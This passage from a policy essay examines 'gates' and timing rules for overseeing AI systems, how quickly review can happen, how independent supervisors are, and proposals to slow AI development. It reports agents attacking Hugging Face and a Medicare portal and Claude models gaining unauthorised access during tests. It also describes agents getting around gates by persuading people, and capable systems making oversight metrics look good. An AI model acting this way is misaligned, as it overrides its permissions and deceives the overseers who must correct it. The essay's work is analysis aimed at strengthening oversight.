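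Even if all four conditions hold, F can still harm S by doing nothing, because a gate stops only actions. An AI system may need a hospital's approval for everything it does, yet the hospital may be unable to run its wards without it. If the supplier threatens to withdraw the system, the hospital will probably give in, although nothing has passed the gate. Republican philosophers hold that people can reduce domination by curbing either the master's power or their own dependence on him. Timing rules curb only the master's power. To be less dependent, the hospital also needs a second supplier or staff who can run the wards by hand, just as a slow bargainer needs an alternative to the deal.

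### Routes around the gate

Developers don't always know where their gates are. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts, but all four happened in tests that should have been closed.

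A company also can't put a gate in front of an agent it doesn't know about. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. They warn that the figure is rough because the survey was done for a vendor of control tools. They propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

An agent can also get around the gate by acting through people. An agent with read-only access to a database can't change it, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that its output may influence people or reach systems with broader permissions. If an agent writes a memo that persuades a manager to dismiss someone, the gate's records show only that the agent wrote the memo.

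The best reply is to put the gate where the harm would happen, such as at the bank, so that it also applies to agents nobody approved. This works for payments and changes to well-guarded systems, but not for persuasion.

Governments can also hold back a whole model, even when they move more slowly than the company that makes it. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reports. But controls on release would have come too late to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were still in internal training and testing.

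### Judging in the time allowed

Some work, like the long calculations behind a delay function, is much easier to check than to do. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for deciding whether a new AI model is safe. Beanstalk's developers misunderstood the thief's proposal even with a day's delay.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to follow a machine's reasoning. The reasoning may be opaque because a company keeps it secret or nobody has the tools to read it, which better laws or tools could change. Or people may be unable to understand it even when all of it is disclosed. By contrast, a diligent reader can understand a 200-page court judgment because the judge and the reader think in the same way.

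More time helps the reader of the judgment, but not someone faced with reasoning that no person could follow. So a timing rule can make up for a machine's speed, but not for a much greater ability to reason. With enough hours, the sped-up twin from bargaining theory would be fairly easy to supervise, but a far more capable system might not be, even if it answered only once a week.

One reply is that overseers can judge results without following the reasoning. Legislators hold central banks to account this way, by looking at inflation and questioning the bankers. Rost accepts that this works as long as the overseers can assess performance for themselves. A system that understands the measures better than its overseers do could make the numbers look good. It might also be the only party able to tell whether those numbers still measured anything valuable.

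S can also refuse any proposal it can't judge in time, but then it loses good proposals along with the bad. When proposals are hard to check, S therefore loses something by waiting, and the argument depends on whether S is willing to accept that loss.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and each review takes six. With one review team, a third of the models would never be reviewed. With two teams, every model would be reviewed, but each report would arrive two months after the next model was ready. If the company had to wait for each review before finishing the next model, it would finish a model every six months.

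The proposal doesn't treat any ratio between building time and review time as safe, because a short review can be better than a long one. It gives more weight to "review debt", the unresolved questions about one model that a company carries into the next. Companies could also start timing the building late or define the review narrowly, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to time both.

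### Rivals and emergencies

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions would cause $50,000 of damage, and a review catches 80% of these. Reviewing an action then prevents $40 of damage on average, which justifies a delay that costs $10. But if the company operating the review bears only a tenth of the damage, each review saves the company just $4, so it does better to skip the review even though society would benefit from it.

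The delay is a greater disadvantage for a party that has rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports wide agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, and that no company can risk slowing down alone. Friedman and Oprea's players could respond to a defection within a second, but an AI company may need months to find out that a rival has sped up. Inspections that revealed this sooner might help the companies cooperate, even if their incentives were otherwise unchanged.

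In an emergency, waiting may do more harm than a mistake, so the overseer may have to let an agent act at once and review the action afterwards. But then whoever can declare an emergency can avoid review before acting.

In an extreme emergency, the Senate of ancient Rome could appoint a dictator with full authority, but for six months at most and only to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. According to Rost, this rule worked because the people around the dictator could watch him and hold him to it. In the twentieth century, by contrast, governments often kept emergency powers well past the emergency. The faster party should therefore have no part in declaring or extending an emergency.

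### Keeping the gatekeeper independent

The faster party doesn't need to break the timing rules if it can influence the people who enforce them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples from other industries. The auditor Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, a client that paid it millions, and both firms collapsed. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. The suggested test of a supervisor's independence is to ask who can dismiss them and who pays their pension.

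Today's AI companies don't pass this test. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues find no AI company that has said who outside the company could stop anything. There is also strong pressure not to stop. They cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Governments also rely on some of the companies they regulate, either for their own operations or for tax revenue.

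A gatekeeper may also have time to object but no power to refuse. National parliaments in the European Union get eight weeks to object that a draft EU law deals with something member states should decide for themselves. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission has to reconsider, but it can still go ahead. The parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012. The Commission withdrew its proposal, but said this was because it lacked support among the member governments. A gatekeeper may also not fully use the power it has. The Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years, yet it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

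The proposed remedy is a supervisor with its own budget. All the AI companies would fund the supervisor, but none would control it. It could halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. Disagreements would move up a fixed series of steps, each with a time limit, so that a company couldn't win by stalling.

Rost doubts that better institutions can solve the problem if the AI system is far more capable than its overseers. A central bank that explains itself poorly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. These checks are largely independent, so one can make up for another's weakness. But they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's performance. If overseers can't judge an AI system's performance, the checks fail together, and the overseers keep the right to override the system but can't use it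 effectively.

Rost considers an extreme case, in which a single system has authority to govern and abilities far beyond those of any human institution. He leaves open whether several such systems could check each other. His conclusion doesn't apply to today's coding agents, but it suggests that a gatekeeper's position could weaken as AI becomes more capable, even if the AI gets no faster.

The gatekeeper's power should also be limited. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of any doorkeeper who can close one "more or less without cost". A gatekeeper that could stop any company's work without giving reasons would dominate those companies and everyone who relied on them. So the gatekeeper would have to explain its refusals, and the people affected would need a way to appeal.

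### How long people took to notice in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 suggest how much time a gate would have to allow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's incident report of August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that OpenAI's engineers had seen unauthorised activity in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

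The other incident, on 18 June, involved OpenAI's agents and a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September.

A one-week challenge period that began when the attack on Hugging Face ended would have expired on the day OpenAI identified the likely culprit. For the Medicare incident, the government would have needed a twelve-week period. Better monitoring would have shortened only part of that time, because 10 to 40 days of it passed after OpenAI knew about the incident.

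These intervals aren't a reliable guide to how long people usually need. They come from two cases that became public, and nobody had a deadline. Incidents that no one has noticed yet aren't in the record, so the typical delay may be longer.

The delays also don't prove that people are falling further behind. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a control lag as AI systems changing faster than people can assess the changes and respond. The gap between what AI can do and what people can control needn't grow during such a lag, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, or a company can hold back a new system until the response is ready. The gap may already be too wide even if it isn't growing, and nobody can measure it directly because there is no common scale for capability and control.

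A delay that stays the same length can still become more dangerous if agents without a spending limit can do more harm in a week than they could a year earlier.

### Limits that go out of date

A limit that suits one generation of AI can fail with the next. An allowance of 20 unreviewed actions may be safe when each action makes one change to one file, but not when a newer agent can rebuild a whole program in a single action. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) connects this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can't foresee a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they see those effects, changing it has become expensive.

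Rules for AI development have the same problem, because limits are often based on test scores and the tests quickly become too easy. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure he thinks will last longer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. The leading companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models to a set standard. OpenAI gave scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures are probably a related quantity on a different scale.

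Pachocki didn't name a first threshold. He also concedes that the score doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. So a limit based on the score could also go out of date, though more slowly.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project says the best approach in principle is probably to limit the risk itself, with independent assessors enforcing the limit, though it expects this to need more preparation and to be hard to do well. Its example is a rule that companies must cause less than 1% existential risk per month. That is less strict than it sounds, since 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year. A limit on risk doesn't go out of date as a test score does, but the assessors would have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about enormously.

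Expiry dates can force people to review old limits on an AI system, provided the dates apply to permissions and not to restrictions. A restriction that lapses without renewal gives the system more freedom because people were slow.

### Slowing the fast party instead

Timing rules make the faster party wait without changing how fast it runs. The alternative is to slow it down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. By September he was arguing that the AI industry had to slow down.

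The most literal way to slow an AI system is to run it on slower hardware, which makes it take longer without making it think any worse. If a system thinks 100 times faster than a person, a 5-minute review gives it the equivalent of about eight hours of human thinking. On hardware 100 times slower, it would get the equivalent of only 5 minutes. Speed made a large difference in an amateur test with the strategy game *StarCraft II*. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about six seconds per reply, won all ten matches against the game's weakest computer opponent. It won two of ten when each reply took five times as long, and none when each took six times as long.

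In that game the opponent keeps moving while the model thinks, so the test shows that slowness can severely impair a capable system. It doesn't show that people could supervise a slowed system, which might still reason in ways they couldn't follow and whose owner could make up for lost output by running more copies. The owner would also lose business to anyone who used normal hardware.

Most recent proposals would slow the development of AI instead. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. It warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace, because they don't exist yet, but it doesn't call for a pause. A comment published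 with the statement warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws went further and urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026). An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which the AI Safety Newsletter covered in 2025, goes further still and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Rost reports over 133,000 signatures.

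Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only so far, because they feel they must stay ahead of China, and that far-reaching global agreements are unlikely. After he published a second essay in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic still hopes to improve the industry by example while itself racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

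President Trump rejected the idea. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Slowing down may shrink the United States' lead less than Trump and others fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates depend on how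 much Chinese companies gain by learning from American models, which outsiders can only guess. Holding back finished models also wouldn't slow development inside the companies, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

A slower pace would give overseers more time to judge each system and update their limits. It wouldn't by itself give them any control, because a system could still dominate people while acting slowly. An agreement to slow down is also itself a gate, and it needs much the same conditions to work. Inspectors would have to find hidden data centres and recognise when a company had passed the agreed limit. Companies would have to lose less by waiting than by breaking the agreement, and be unable to get the limit raised whenever it began to hold them back.
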